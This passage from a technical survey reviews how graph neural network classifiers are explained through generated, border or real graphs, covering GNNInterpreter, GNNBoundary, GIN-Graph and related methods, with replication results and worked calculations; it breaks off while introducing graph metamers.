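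Identical results are odd, because even a weak extra term would normally change the search slightly. Perhaps the cosine was already close to 1, where its gradient vanishes, or perhaps the public code doesn't apply the term as the paper describes. Vasilcoiu and colleagues wrote to the original authors about several discrepancies between the paper and the code but received no reply.

### How one edge can change the class

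To find out why so many runs fail, Vasilcoiu and colleagues tracked the size and class probability of the graphs during the search. Some runs stayed at a probability of 0 for all 2,000 iterations. On House-X, this happened with seed 0, while seed 2 succeeded with the same settings. Other runs found a large graph with a high probability but lost it as the budget penalty removed edges. Vasilcoiu and colleagues suggest keeping the best graph from a run instead of the last one.

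They attribute much of this instability to the sudden jumps in class probability that a single edge can cause on small graphs. The Motif training data even require such jumps, because the Others class consists of graphs whose motif lacks one edge. A classifier that changed its output only gradually would misclassify those graphs. But the jumps leave gradient ascent with little guidance until nearly all the right edges are in place, even though the search uses relaxed edges.

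A rough calculation shows how this affects the four motifs. Suppose the search draws random graphs with 20 nodes and an average of 20 edges. Each of the 190 possible edges is then present with probability p = 20/190. The expected number of copies of a motif is the number of ways to place it on the 20 nodes, times p once for each of its edges. Ignoring colors, this gives:

| Motif | Ways to place it | Edges | Expected copies per graph | Good runs |
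|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 930,240 | 6 | 1.3 | 41% |
| House-X | 465,120 | 8 | 0.007 | 11% |
| Complete-4 | 4,845 | 6 | 0.007 | 6% |
| Complete-5 | 15,504 | 10 | 0.000003 | 7% |

House appears by chance about once per graph, so the search soon has something to build on, whereas the other motifs hardly ever appear. This agrees with Vasilcoiu and colleagues' explanation for the runs that never leave 0, and they recommend sampling larger graphs for such classes. They also suggest that the complete motifs do badly because they are more common in random graphs than House, but the calculation shows that they are less common. How often a motif appears by chance does not explain everything, since Complete-5 is far rarer than Complete-4 but has about as many good runs.

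### Larger graphs: Reddit-Binary

If single edges cause the trouble, larger graphs should be easier. Vasilcoiu and colleagues tested this on Reddit-Binary, a dataset of 2,000 Reddit threads. Each node is a user, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. Question-and-answer threads have 641 users on average, and discussions have 218. The classifier labeled 86.5 percent of threads correctly. The researchers ran only ten searches per class, with a limit of 50 nodes, because the searches required a lot of computation.

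For question-and-answer threads, the search worked as intended, shrinking the graphs while raising their class probability. The final graphs had a few nodes with many neighbors, which fits threads where a few experts answer many questions. For discussions, the explanation graphs reached a class probability of 0.989 but looked almost random, and random graphs with 50 nodes scored the same, so "discussion" is another default class.

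Vasilcoiu and colleagues conclude from this that GNNInterpreter works best on large graphs. They have little evidence for this, only one class and ten seeds. Even the best run for that class reached 0.892, just below their threshold for a good run.

The type of pattern may matter more than the size of the graphs. A node with many neighbors resembles a star, and the Star class succeeded in all 100 runs on much smaller graphs. A large star that loses one edge is still nearly a star, so the class probability need not change abruptly. Most runs on MUTAG were also good, although it has the smallest graphs of the four original datasets in the repetition.

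### A second rerun

Yue and colleagues ran GNNInterpreter with 1,000 different combinations of settings and picked the best graphs by eye, using what they knew about the datasets. They found acceptable graphs for Complete-5, Red Cyclic and the Shape classes, but none for House, House-X, Complete-4, Green Cyclic or Acyclic. They were comparing GNNInterpreter with their own method, but they gave GNNInterpreter up to twice as much training time and many more attempts.

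The rerun measured how well the graphs matched the known patterns in the data. By that standard, Wang and Shen's explanation graph for House-X also fails, although it led them to a real weakness of the classifier. The rerun therefore shows that GNNInterpreter often fails to recover the pattern behind the labels, but not how often its graphs misrepresent what the classifier learned.

### Which of the original claims stand

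Vasilcoiu and colleagues checked four claims from the original paper and most clearly confirmed the one about speed. A single GNNInterpreter search is much faster than XGNN on MUTAG, the only dataset on which they ran both.

The claim that GNNInterpreter handles different kinds of node and edge features partly holds. The repetition produced good runs on datasets with colored nodes, colored edges or neither. It did not include ColorConsistency, the only dataset with both, so the only evidence for that case is the original experiment.

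They reject the claim that GNNInterpreter's graphs represent a class better than XGNN's. On MUTAG, GNNInterpreter's graphs did not look clearly more like real molecules of either class than XGNN's did. GNNExplainer's graphs looked more realistic than GNNInterpreter's, with carbon rings for both classes and a nitro group for the mutagenic one. But that comparison is uneven because GNNExplainer can only select parts of real molecules.

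The most important claim is that GNNInterpreter produces faithful and realistic graphs without requiring expert knowledge of the data. According to the journal article, this holds for datasets with large graphs but not for the others, whereas Vasilcoiu and colleagues report only that they could not validate it in their abstract for the NeurIPS 2024 conference. Users do need expert knowledge on the smaller datasets, because they have to tune several settings and judge which results make sense. It is less clear whether the graphs are faithful. The best evidence that they can be comes from the tests with false motifs and nitro groups, which neither later team repeated.

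## GNNBoundary: graphs on the border between two classes

Every explanation graph pictured in *GNNInterpreter* has a class probability of 1, so none shows how much of a pattern the classifier needs before it chooses a class. The mutagenic graph had five nitro groups, but in the tests on random graphs the usual prediction changed between three groups and four. In *GNNBoundary*, Wang and Shen (2024) look for graphs at the point where the prediction changes. They still search by gradient, but now for a graph to which the classifier assigns two classes with equal probability.

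### What a border graph can show

A classifier divides all possible graphs into regions, one for each class. On the border between two regions, both classes have the same probability and every other class has a lower one. Suppose a classifier for the Motif dataset gives a graph these class scores:

| | House | House-X | Complete-4 | Complete-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Probability | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

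This graph is on the border between House and House-X. An exact tie is almost impossible to reach, so Wang and Shen accept any graph for which both probabilities are between 0.45 and 0.55. The two scores can then differ by at most 0.2.

A small change to a border graph can decide its class. If an extra edge raises the House score from 3 to 4, the probability of House rises from 0.49 to 0.73. In a graph that scores 12 for House and 3 for House-X, the same one-point increase changes the probability by less than 0.0001. A researcher can alter a border graph one node or edge at a time and see which class each change makes more likely, at least for similar graphs. Unlike separate pictures of each class, border graphs can also show which classes the network is likely to confuse.

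### Which classes share a border

Some classes have no common border because a third class always lies between them. Wang and Shen test each pair of classes as follows.

1. Take one graph from each class and compute its vector in the last hidden layer.
2. Move in a straight line from one vector to the other, and apply the network's final layer at each point.
3. Count the two graphs as a success if no third class has the highest score anywhere on the line.
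4. Repeat with many pairs of graphs. The share of successes is the degree of adjacency, and the classes count as neighbors if it exceeds 0.8.

The final layer is linear, so the class scores change at a constant rate along the line. If a graph from class A scores (4,0,3) for classes A, B and C, and a graph from class B scores (0,4,3), the scores halfway are (2,2,3). Class C has the highest score there, so the attempt fails. If the second graph had scored (0,4,0), the halfway scores would be (2,2,1.5) and the attempt would succeed.

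A successful test shows only that a border graph could exist, because a point on the line may not be the vector of any actual graph. The result also depends on which graphs are used. Wang and Shen used 10,000 pairs of graphs made with GNNInterpreter so that the method would not need access to the training data. But in the replication by Vasilcoiu and colleagues, most GNNInterpreter runs failed for three of the four motifs.

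### Why maximizing both scores is not enough

Maximizing the sum of the two class scores, the simplest objective, would not reliably produce a graph on the border. A graph with scores of 10 and 2 has a higher sum than one with scores of 5 and 5, but its probability of belonging to one class is 0.9997. Combining the features of both classes does not guarantee equal probabilities either. As a baseline, Wang and Shen joined random training graphs from two classes by a random edge. For House-X and Complete-5, the joined graphs had an average probability of 0.993 for Complete-5 and 0.007 for House-X.

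A more common choice is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −½ log p₁ − ½ log p₂,

which is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5. Its gradient with respect to a class score is p − 0.5 for the two border classes and p for all others. Minimizing it therefore lowers the score of a border class whenever that class has a probability above 0.5. The search can reach a tie by removing the leading class's features, and may end with a graph that has little in common with either class.

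Wang and Shen want a graph that resembles both classes as much as possible, so they minimize

L = β Σ_other p_k² s_k − α Σ_behind (1 − p_b)² s_b.

The first sum covers the classes that are not on the border. The second includes a border class only while its probability is below the highest class probability. The constants α and β weight the two sums, and the gradient is computed with the probabilities held fixed. The next table compares the two objectives, with α = β = 1, for a graph that is still clearly a House. A positive number means that a higher score improves the objective.

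| Class | Score | Probability | Cross-entropy | GNNBoundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 3 | 0.831 | −0.331 | 0 |
| House-X | 1 | 0.112 | +0.388 | +0.788 |
| Complete-4 | 0 | 0.041 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Complete-5 | −1 | 0.015 | −0.015 | −0.0002 |

Cross-entropy pushes the House score down and the House-X score up. The new objective pushes only the House-X score, about twice as strongly. The House score may still fall, because any change to the graph can affect all four scores. The new objective's push also doesn't weaken much near the border. When the less likely class has a probability of 0.49, the push on its score is still 0.26, compared with 0.01 from cross-entropy. This should speed up the search, but it could also carry the graph past the border.

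Unlike GNNInterpreter, GNNBoundary has no term that rewards similarity to the training graphs. It can therefore produce a graph that is tied between the two classes but looks unlike anything in the data.

### The changing budget weight

GNNBoundary samples relaxed edges as GNNInterpreter does and uses the same budget penalty. The penalty's weight changes during the run, as in GNNInterpreter's public code, but by a different rule. It grows by a constant factor while the graph is near the border and shrinks by another constant factor otherwise, never falling below its starting value.

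For example, suppose the weight starts at 1 and the two factors are 1.1 and 0.95. After ten iterations near the border, the weight is 2.59. If the shrinking graph then leaves the border, the weight falls for up to 18 iterations, which gives the search a chance to return to the border.

A run ends when the average graph is near the border and smaller than the budget. The average graph can still have fractional edges, so a graph with whole edges drawn from the same probabilities may be farther from the border.

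### Datasets and success rates

Wang and Shen tested the method on three classifiers. The Motif classifier was 99 percent accurate on test graphs. This version of the dataset has only the four motif classes, without the Others class from the earlier experiments, so the classifier never had to learn to reject a motif with a missing edge. Collab contains networks of scientific collaborators from high-energy physics, condensed-matter physics and astrophysics, and its classifier was 74 percent accurate. Enzymes has only 600 graphs, divided into six classes of enzyme labeled EC1 to EC6. Its classifier was 52 percent accurate, compared with 17 percent for random guessing among six equally common classes.

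In the adjacency test, three of the six pairs of classes in Motif shared a border, as did two of the three in Collab and six of the fifteen in Enzymes. The Motif classes form a chain that runs from Complete-4 through House and House-X to Complete-5. These motifs have 6, 6, 8 and 10 edges, so the classifier may be sorting them largely along a single scale related to the number of edges, though Wang and Shen do not discuss this.

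GNNBoundary generated 500 border graphs for each neighboring pair, and the average probabilities for the two classes were all between 0.47 and 0.53. These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the program accepts only graphs with both probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, while the baseline of joined training graphs had no such filter. A better test is how often the search reaches the border. GNNBoundary ran the search 1,000 times per pair with each objective and counted a run as successful if it reached the border within 500 iterations.

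| Pair | Success, GNNBoundary | Success, cross-entropy | Iterations, GNNBoundary | Iterations, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, House-X | 86% | 80% | 136 | 180 |
| House, Complete-4 | 100% | 100% | 20 | 25 |
| House-X, Complete-5 | 76% | 55% | 179 | 159 |
| High-energy, condensed-matter | 100% | 95% | 47 | 51 |
| High-energy, astrophysics | 100% | 98% | 16 | 17 |
| EC1, EC4 | 63% | 47% | 178 | 225 |
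| EC1, EC5 | 96% | 87% | 88 | 87 |
| EC1, EC6 | 75% | 25% | 139 | 180 |
| EC2, EC3 | 74% | 66% | 136 | 172 |
| EC4, EC5 | 57% | 43% | 168 | 252 |
| EC5, EC6 | 100% | 98% | 80 | 116 |

The new objective succeeded more often for every pair except House and Complete-4, where both objectives always succeeded. It took slightly longer on two pairs, but the averages include only successful runs, so a method that also completes difficult runs can look slower. With the new objective, 43 percent of runs still failed for the EC4 and EC5 pair.

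### What the border graphs looked like

GNNBoundary's border graph between House and House-X had four purple nodes, although each motif has only one. A person might expect a house with one diagonal instead. The border graph between House and Complete-4 had a single purple node. Wang and Shen suggest that the difference arises because Complete-4 has no purple node. If so, adding another purple node to the House and Complete-4 graph should make House more likely, but they did not try this.

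GNNBoundary acknowledges that the border graphs do not fully match human expectations, and takes this as a sign that the network's rules differ from ours. That is possible, but many different graphs may give the two classes equal scores, so one odd example cannot show which rule produced the tie.

### Margin, thickness and complexity

Wang and Shen also use the border graphs to measure the border itself. The margin is the shortest distance between the embedding of a graph in one class and that of a border graph:

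margin = min ‖ψ(G₁) − ψ(G₁₂)‖,

where G₁ belongs to class 1, G₁₂ is on its border with class 2, and ψ gives the embedding after pooling. A larger margin should make it harder for a small change to push a graph into the other class. The thickness is based on the same distance, but counts only the part of the line between the two embeddings where class 1 has a lead of less than 0.75 in probability:

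thickness = average of ‖ψ(G₁) − ψ(G₁₂)‖ × (share of the line where p₁ − p₂ < 0.75).

Suppose there are two classes, and a class 1 graph is at a distance of 10 from the border graph and scores 8 points higher for class 1 than for class 2. If the remaining layers are linear, this lead shrinks steadily to 0 along the line from the class 1 graph to the border graph. The two class probabilities differ by less than 0.75 once the lead is below 1.95, which is the last 24 percent of the line, so the thickness is 2.4. If the class 1 graph were half as far away, with a lead of 4, the thickness would still be 2.4 but the margin would drop from 10 to 5.

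The margin therefore depends heavily on which class graphs are used. A graph barely inside the region would have a margin close to 0. Wang and Shen again used graphs from GNNInterpreter, which are extreme by design, so their margins may be a poor guide to real graphs. Still, some of the results agree with the classifiers' errors. High-energy physics had a smaller margin toward astrophysics than toward condensed-matter physics, and the classifier also confused it with astrophysics more often. Wang and Shen report similar agreement for Motif and Enzymes, but discuss only one comparison per dataset.

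The thickest border in Collab, at 11.52, ran from high-energy toward condensed-matter physics. Wang and Shen infer that the classifier may be more robust there, because earlier research had linked thick borders to robustness. They did not alter any graphs to test this. Neither distance can be compared between networks, because doubling all the embeddings and halving the next layer's weights would double both distances without changing any prediction.

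Complexity describes how the border graphs are spread out in the last hidden layer. If that layer has D dimensions, and q_i is the share of the spread along the i-th of D perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix), then

complexity = −Σ q_i log q_i / log D.

The formula gives 0 if all the border graphs lie on one line and 1 if they spread equally in every direction. With two dimensions and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.47. The values were between 0.08 and 0.23 for Enzymes, between 0.02 and 0.05 for Collab, and below 0.000001 for Motif. Wang and Shen had expected this order because real data and more classes should require more complicated rules. But in the last hidden layer the border between two classes is always flat, so the formula cannot measure how winding it is. A low value may mean only that the search keeps finding similar graphs.

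### Two repetitions in 2025

Two teams independently repeated the work and published their results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In *[RE] GNNBoundary: Finding Boundaries and Going Beyond Them*, Bertrand, Bierling and colleagues (2025) reran the experiments on the original datasets and added two real-world datasets. They also developed another baseline, tuned the settings and tried different probability ranges for accepting a border graph.

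They confirmed that the adjacency test reliably identifies neighboring classes. GNNBoundary also outperformed cross-entropy, but only after intensive tuning. Without that tuning, the search did not reliably reach the border. This weakens the case for the new objective, because anyone explaining an unfamiliar classifier would have to repeat the tuning. The original paper's list of settings includes the temperature and step size but omits α, β and the numbers that control the budget weight.

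The border measures were the least reproducible. Bertrand and colleagues obtained values that differed widely from the published ones, and concluded that the measures are neither reliable nor precise. The comparisons between margins and classification errors are also doubtful, because they depend on differences between such values.

In the other repetition, *[RE] GNNBoundary: Towards Explaining Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Decision Boundaries*, Chatupanyachotikul, Horns and Nastase (2025) likewise found that the method reliably produces border graphs in some settings but is highly sensitive to the choice of settings and often has trouble converging. They also found that the generated graphs vary little and often come from a single region of the border, a problem that a high success rate would not reveal. More runs may therefore add little new information about where the classifier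 changes its prediction. If the graphs miss a part of the border that lies closer to the class, the calculated margin will be too large.

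## Keeping generated graphs close to real ones: GIN-Graph and its alternatives

GNNBoundary's objective has no term for realism. GNNInterpreter's has one, but it only compares embeddings, and even a graph with bonds between nearly all pairs of atoms can match those. A stronger safeguard is a second model that has learned what real graphs look like. GIN-Graph, by Yue, Qu and Gan, trains one together with its generator. But the more this second model shapes an explanation graph, the harder it is to tell which parts come from the classifier.

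### How GIN-Graph trains its generator

GIN-Graph is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into edge probabilities and node features. The discriminator receives real and generated graphs and learns to rate the real ones higher. The classifier under study, whose weights stay fixed, receives the same generated graphs. In outline, the generator learns to lower the loss

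L = (1 − λ) L_real + λ L_class.

L_real is low when the discriminator rates the generated graphs as real, and L_class is low when the classifier assigns them to the target class. The weight λ starts small, so that the generator learns to make plausible graphs before L_class has much influence, and then grows during training. If L_class is the usual −log p_c, its gradient with respect to the class score has size 1 − p_c, which is only 0.01 once the class probability p_c reaches 0.99. After that, training mostly makes the graphs more realistic, even with a large λ.

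The program samples edges with the same kind of relaxation as GNNInterpreter. If the data have k types of edge, each pair of nodes gets a list of k + 1 probabilities, with the extra entry for "no edge". The main difference is that the probabilities depend on the random input. In the four-node example, a GAN could generate a star for some inputs and a triangle for others, which a single table of independent edge probabilities cannot do. But the class term does not reward this variety, and GANs often produce only a few kinds of output.

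### Results on four datasets

Yue and colleagues grade each explanation graph with a validation score that combines the class probability, the similarity to the class's embeddings, and how close the average number of neighbors per node is to that of real graphs. The last part catches nearly complete graphs, since each atom in a complete graph of 12 has 11 neighbors, while atoms in MUTAG average about two. But it can't distinguish a chain of 18 atoms from a star of 18, because both have the same average, even though the star's central atom would need 17 bonds.

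The table gives the average scores of the ten and the hundred best graphs from each method. Yue and colleagues did not run XGNN.

| Class | GIN-Graph, top 10 | GNNInterpreter, top 10 | GIN-Graph, top 100 | GNNInterpreter, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.417 |
| Non-mutagenic | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| Lollipop | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.782 |
| Wheel | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.765 | 0.486 |
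| Grid | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.969 | 0.671 |
| Star | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.986 | 0.323 |
| House | 0.970 | 0.119 | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| House-X | 0.934 | 0.090 | 0.675 | 0.009 |
| Complete-4 | 0.914 | 0.150 | 0.704 | 0.141 |
| Complete-5 | 0.813 | 0.477 | 0.698 | 0.049 |
| Red Cyclic | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.606 | 0.260 |
| Green Cyclic | 0.007 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Acyclic | 0.004 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

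On MUTAG and Shape, GNNInterpreter's ten best graphs score nearly as high as GIN-Graph's, and slightly higher for the Wheel class, but its next ninety are much worse. On Motif, GNNInterpreter fails almost completely, while GIN-Graph generates all four motifs correctly.

The score favors GIN-Graph to some extent, because it rewards realism, which the discriminator trains the generator to produce. Yue and colleagues judged GIN-Graph's explanation graphs for Green Cyclic and Acyclic acceptable by eye, yet even the ten best graphs for these classes score almost 0. Either the score doesn't capture what makes these graphs acceptable, or the graphs look better than they are.

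On MUTAG, GIN-Graph generates molecules made mostly of carbon, like real ones, which Yue and colleagues consider a strength. But the discriminator would push the generator toward carbon even if the classifier ignored it.

### Pruning the training graphs

A Motif graph has more than 50 nodes, and only four or five of them belong to the motif. When Yue and colleagues trained GIN-Graph on whole graphs, it therefore generated whole graphs, with a dense cluster where the motif should have been and sparse connections elsewhere. To get the motif alone, they pruned the training data before training.

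The pruning program removes a tenth of a graph's nodes, runs the classifier on the rest, and keeps or discards the change depending on the class probability. As described in the paper, the program keeps changes that lower the probability, but this is presumably a slip, since it would remove the motif first. The program stops after 20 successful or 20 failed attempts. Twenty successful attempts would reduce a 60-node graph to about seven nodes. The motifs survived at every setting Yue and colleagues tried, but so did some extra nodes, even with limits of 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.

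This weakens the results on Motif, because the "real" graphs are little more than motifs after pruning, and the generator could learn to produce a house from the discriminator alone. Retraining the generator with λ at 0 would show how much the class term adds. The pruned graphs may be the better explanation, because the classifier selected them directly, without a second network generating new versions.

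Pruning also depends on the graphs having a compact motif. On MUTAG, it tended to keep nitro groups but break carbon rings, so Yue and colleagues used it only for the Motif and Cyclicity datasets.

### Diffusion, graphons and ready-made motifs

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from graphs, so it can turn a random graph into a realistic one in many small steps. *D4Explainer* (2023) uses the classifier to guide these steps. At each step, the diffusion model predicts what the finished graph might look like. *D4Explainer* draws K candidates from that prediction, keeps the one to which the classifier assigns the highest class probability, and continues from it with a little less noise.

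This needs only the classifier's output, not its gradient. *Gen-GraphEx*, another generator meant to stay close to the data, also works without access to the hidden layers. But the search is limited to graphs that the diffusion model proposes. If a pattern appears in one candidate out of 1,000 and K is 10, only about 1 percent of steps will include a candidate with that pattern. The method may therefore never reveal a rule that real graphs rarely trigger.

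Graphon-Explainer uses a simpler model of the data, a graphon, which it estimates for each class. A graphon is a function W(x, y) with values between 0 and 1. To draw a graph from it, a program gives each node a random position between 0 and 1 and joins nodes at positions x and y with probability W(x, y). People can plot and inspect this function, unlike the weights of a GAN. But once the positions are fixed, the program draws each edge independently, so an exact motif such as a six-membered ring appears only by chance.

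Yu and Gao attribute the missing rings in earlier explanation graphs of molecules to XGNN adding one atom at a time and GNNInterpreter using average embeddings. MAGE instead builds its graphs from whole motifs, including complete rings. This makes the graphs much easier for a chemist to read but limits what they can show. If a classifier only counted oxygen atoms, MAGE would have to show this through motifs that contain oxygen, and the reader would probably conclude that the classifier recognizes those motifs.

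### Sampling in proportion to the reward

*XInsight* (Laird, Madushanka and colleagues, 2023) aims for varied graphs, whereas the methods above aim for realistic ones. Its generator adds nodes and edges one at a time, like XGNN's, but learns to produce each graph G with a probability proportional to its reward R(G). The reward is the class probability times a constant α if the classifier assigns the graph to the target class, and 0 otherwise.

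The training method, called a generative flow network, rests on a balance condition. Let P_F be the probability that the generator follows a particular route to G, and P_B the probability of taking that route when dismantling G step by step. Training adjusts both, along with a constant Z, until every route satisfies

Z × P_F = R(G) × P_B.

The probability of generating G is the sum of the probabilities of all routes to it. The values of P_B for one graph add up to 1, so this sum is R(G)/Z. Two graphs with equal rewards, like the star and the triangle, are therefore generated equally often, whereas XGNN might converge on either one.

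XInsight's reward hardly distinguishes good explanations from poor ones. With two classes, every graph assigned to the target class has a class probability of at least 0.5, so a graph at 0.999 is only about twice as likely to be sampled as one at 0.51. The constant α cancels out of this ratio. A perfectly trained XInsight would therefore sample almost evenly from the graphs the classifier assigns to the target class, most of which may not resemble any graph in the data.

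Laird and colleagues generated 16 compounds for a MUTAG classifier with 89 percent accuracy and projected their embeddings onto a plane, where they saw five groups. The groups differed in lipophilicity (the tendency to dissolve in fat), which was generally higher for compounds classified as mutagenic. One group had low lipophilicity but was still classified as mutagenic. In a sample of 32 real molecules from MUTAG, the mutagenic ones had an average lipophilicity of 4.14, compared with 2.18 for the others.

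This fits the findings of Debnath and colleagues, but with 16 compounds in five groups, each group has only about three. The comparison of real molecules also shows only that lipophilicity correlates with mutagenicity in the data. Carbon rings raise lipophilicity, so a classifier that responds to rings could produce the same groups.

### Requesting a class and a motif together

Teufel, Binz and Friederich (2026), in *Generating Graphs for a Reason*, specify both the class and the motif before generating a graph, rather than generating a graph and then looking for the motif that explains its class. The motifs come from MEGAN, a GNN that marks the important nodes and edges with each prediction. Clustering these marked pieces gives "concepts", each of which usually corresponds to a recurring motif.

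The generator uses flow matching, which, like diffusion, turns random graphs into realistic ones step by step. After training it on unlabeled graphs, Teufel and colleagues freeze its weights and train two small add-on networks, one for the requested property and one for the concept. In the final version, the program generates 16 graphs in parallel, and at intermediate steps it duplicates those that MEGAN rates closest to the request and drops the worst.

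On artificial graphs with known motifs, the share that met both requests rose from 4 percent without guidance to 54 percent with it. On molecules, where the property was calculated lipophilicity, the share rose from 0.3 to 68 percent, but only 36 percent of the molecules were distinct.

The motif can stay the same while the predicted class changes, so comparing the generated graphs can suggest what the classifier requires besides the motif. Teufel and colleagues tried this with a MEGAN model trained on Ames test results. For one concept, aromatic amines, the molecule classified as mutagenic had its amine group across the ring from an acetamido group, which can stabilize the reactive form that damages DNA. In the molecule classified as non-mutagenic, the amine was next to a chlorine atom, a pattern that chemists associate with lower activity.

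Teufel and colleagues call this reading a conjecture. The classifier correctly labeled only 76 percent of held-out compounds, so a molecule that looks chemically sensible may be misclassified. The concepts also vary somewhat between training runs.

### Explanations from real graphs

Another way to keep explanations realistic is to avoid generating graphs. Lu and colleagues make three objections to maximizing the class probability. First, the search tends to miss partly learned patterns. Second, a single graph cannot represent a class whose graphs vary. Third, people have little reason to trust a graph from a second black box if the only evidence for it is the probability that the search maximized. *GNNInterpreter* lists the absence of another black box among its advantages over XGNN, and GIN-Graph lacks that advantage.

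Their own method, GNNAnatomy, describes each real graph by its graphlets, which are small connected patterns. There are two graphlets with three nodes, six with four and 21 with five, or 29 in all. For each size, the program works out what share of the connected pieces of a graph has each shape. It then fits a simple model to the GNN's class probabilities,

p = softmax(Wf + b),

where f is the list of 29 shares and W and b are adjustable numbers. The explanation for a class is the graphlet that adds the most to the class's score, on average over its graphs.

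The four-node example shows why this can work better than a picture. If a graph has m edges, P three-node paths and T triangles, its sum of squared degrees is

S = 2m + 2P + 6T.

A linear model fitted to the raw counts of many graphs would recover this rule exactly, whereas an optimized graph shows only a star or a triangle. GNNAnatomy uses graphlet shares instead of counts, which loses some of this information. For example, every connected three-node piece of a star or a four-node path is itself a path, so the two graphs have the same three-node shares even though they score 12 and 10. Only their shares of larger graphlets differ.

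Using shares also makes the explanation ambiguous. Suppose two graphlets of the same size have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and weights of 1 and 5. They contribute 0.8 and 1.0, so the second is the explanation. Adding 2 to both weights and subtracting 2 from b changes no prediction, because the shares of each size add up to 1. But the contributions become 2.4 and 1.4, so the first becomes the explanation.

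Lu and colleagues tested GNNAnatomy on GNNs trained without node features. On a dataset where each graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, they found that a triangle is enough for the GNN to identify a house. They warn that the GNN may therefore misclassify any graph with a triangle as a house. They also repeated the analysis ten times, each time using about half of the graphlets, chosen at random. The explanation was a triangle in five runs and a triangle with one extra edge in the other five. But the triangle was always among the candidates, so the test does not show what happens when the right graphlet is missing.

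That situation came up on MUTAG. No graphlet with up to five nodes can contain a benzene ring, so Lu and colleagues added a six-node ring by hand because they knew it mattered. They report that GNNAnatomy found the ring together with the structures of NO₂ and NH₂. But the GNN received no atom types, so it could not tell a nitro group from any other group shaped like a fork with two ends.

On Reddit-Binary, the explanation for question-and-answer threads was a pattern in which two central users connect to all the others. The explanation for discussions was a star with an extra branch. When Lu and colleagues removed edges from the question-and-answer pattern, the remaining graphs often contained the branching pattern, and the GNN tended to switch its prediction to "discussion". Random graphs contain many such branches, which may explain why they scored so high for the discussion class in Vasilcoiu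 and colleagues' experiments.

When a class has several patterns, a researcher can select a subset of graphs on a scatterplot and get a separate explanation for it. Other methods also build on real graphs. PAGE groups a class's graphs by their embeddings and looks for a subgraph common to each group. GLGExplainer clusters explanations of single predictions and combines the clusters into a logical formula, such as "a nitro group or fused rings".

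All these methods share a weakness. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, we cannot use a model fitted to real graphs to determine which one the GNN uses. A generated graph can contain one without the other.

### Pictures or text

Realistic graphs can still be hard to read. In large networks, such as records of bank transfers, a node may have thousands of others within two steps, and the same pattern with the same features rarely appears twice. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which explains GNNs that classify individual nodes, therefore uses written rules instead of pictures.

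The program picks a few typical nodes, called exemplars, whose embeddings are among the nearest neighbors of many other nodes with the same predicted class. A large language model then receives examples of nodes that an exemplar represents and nodes that it does not, and writes a short Python function to separate them. The program returns the function's errors to the language model, which revises the function until it is accurate enough or the attempts run out. The language model then translates the function into English. For example, a rule for fraudulent accounts might mention an average transfer below $100 and more than ten transfers a week.

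In a study with 60 participants, Armgaan and colleagues found that people preferred the written rules to pictures of subgraphs. This preference does not show that the rules helped people predict the GNN's behavior better, and it may not hold for molecules, whose pictures are small and familiar to chemists. Text also makes a rule look more definite than it is, because the program checks the rule only against a sample of nodes.

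### What realism can hide

Maximizing the class score can conflict with keeping the graph realistic. Suppose a classifier gives a typical nitro compound a class score of 5 and a chain of chlorine atoms a score of 8, and a model of real molecules gives them log-probabilities of −20 and −50, respectively. If a search maximizes the class score plus κ times the log-probability, the nitro compound's total is 5 − 20κ and the chlorine chain's is 8 − 50κ. The search returns the chlorine chain if κ is below 0.1 and the nitro compound if κ is above 0.1. Both results accurately reflect how the classifier scores graphs, but a researcher who tries only one value of κ sees only one of them.

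For example, GIN-Graph drew the House-X motif correctly, which Yue and colleagues count as a success. GNNInterpreter drew it incorrectly, but that graph led Wang and Shen to the false motifs that fooled the classifier. They would have had no reason to look for those motifs if the graph had been correct.

In Teufel and colleagues' experiments with artificial graphs, a realistic generator strongly favored familiar combinations of concept and property. With both add-on networks but no selection among parallel graphs, it met 65 percent of requests for a property that was common among real graphs with the requested concept, but only 11 percent of requests for a rare one. Selection raised these figures to 93 and 41 percent. A generator used for explanation probably has the same bias, so it may miss a rule that depends on an unusual combination, even if the classifier follows that rule consistently.

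Weakening the model of real graphs only partly helps, because the search may then return the chains and nearly complete graphs that Yue and colleagues found for the non-mutagenic class. Repeating the search with several weights, including one run without the class term, is more informative. Features that appear only when the class term is on must come from the classifier, while those that appear in every run may come from the data alone. Every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, so a sufficiently realistic generator will produce nitro groups for both classes, whether or not the classifier responds to them. To test whether it does, a researcher has to replace the group and run the classifier again.

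## Graph metamers: different inputs with the same internal activations

A graph metamer is a graph that differs from a reference graph in many places but produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of a network. The word comes from research on color vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Unlike feature visualization, which is used to find what a network responds to, metamers show which differences between graphs have little effect on the layer's activations.

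In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks that recognize images and spoken words. They started from white noise and changed it until a chosen layer responded as it did to a real image or recording. When they matched a late layer, the networks still recognized the results, but people did little better than chance. They counted an attempt as successful only if the activations matched far better than those of two random training examples and the network gave the metamer the same label as the original.

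In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, published in October 2025, Xu and colleagues applied the idea to GNNs that classify individual nodes. If h is the chosen layer's activations for the reference graph and h′ its activations for the graph under construction, the search minimizes

L = ‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖².

One version keeps the reference's edges and changes the node features. The other changes the edges.

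### Hard values forward, soft gradients backward

In the search for features, each entry starts at

x_soft = μ + τε,

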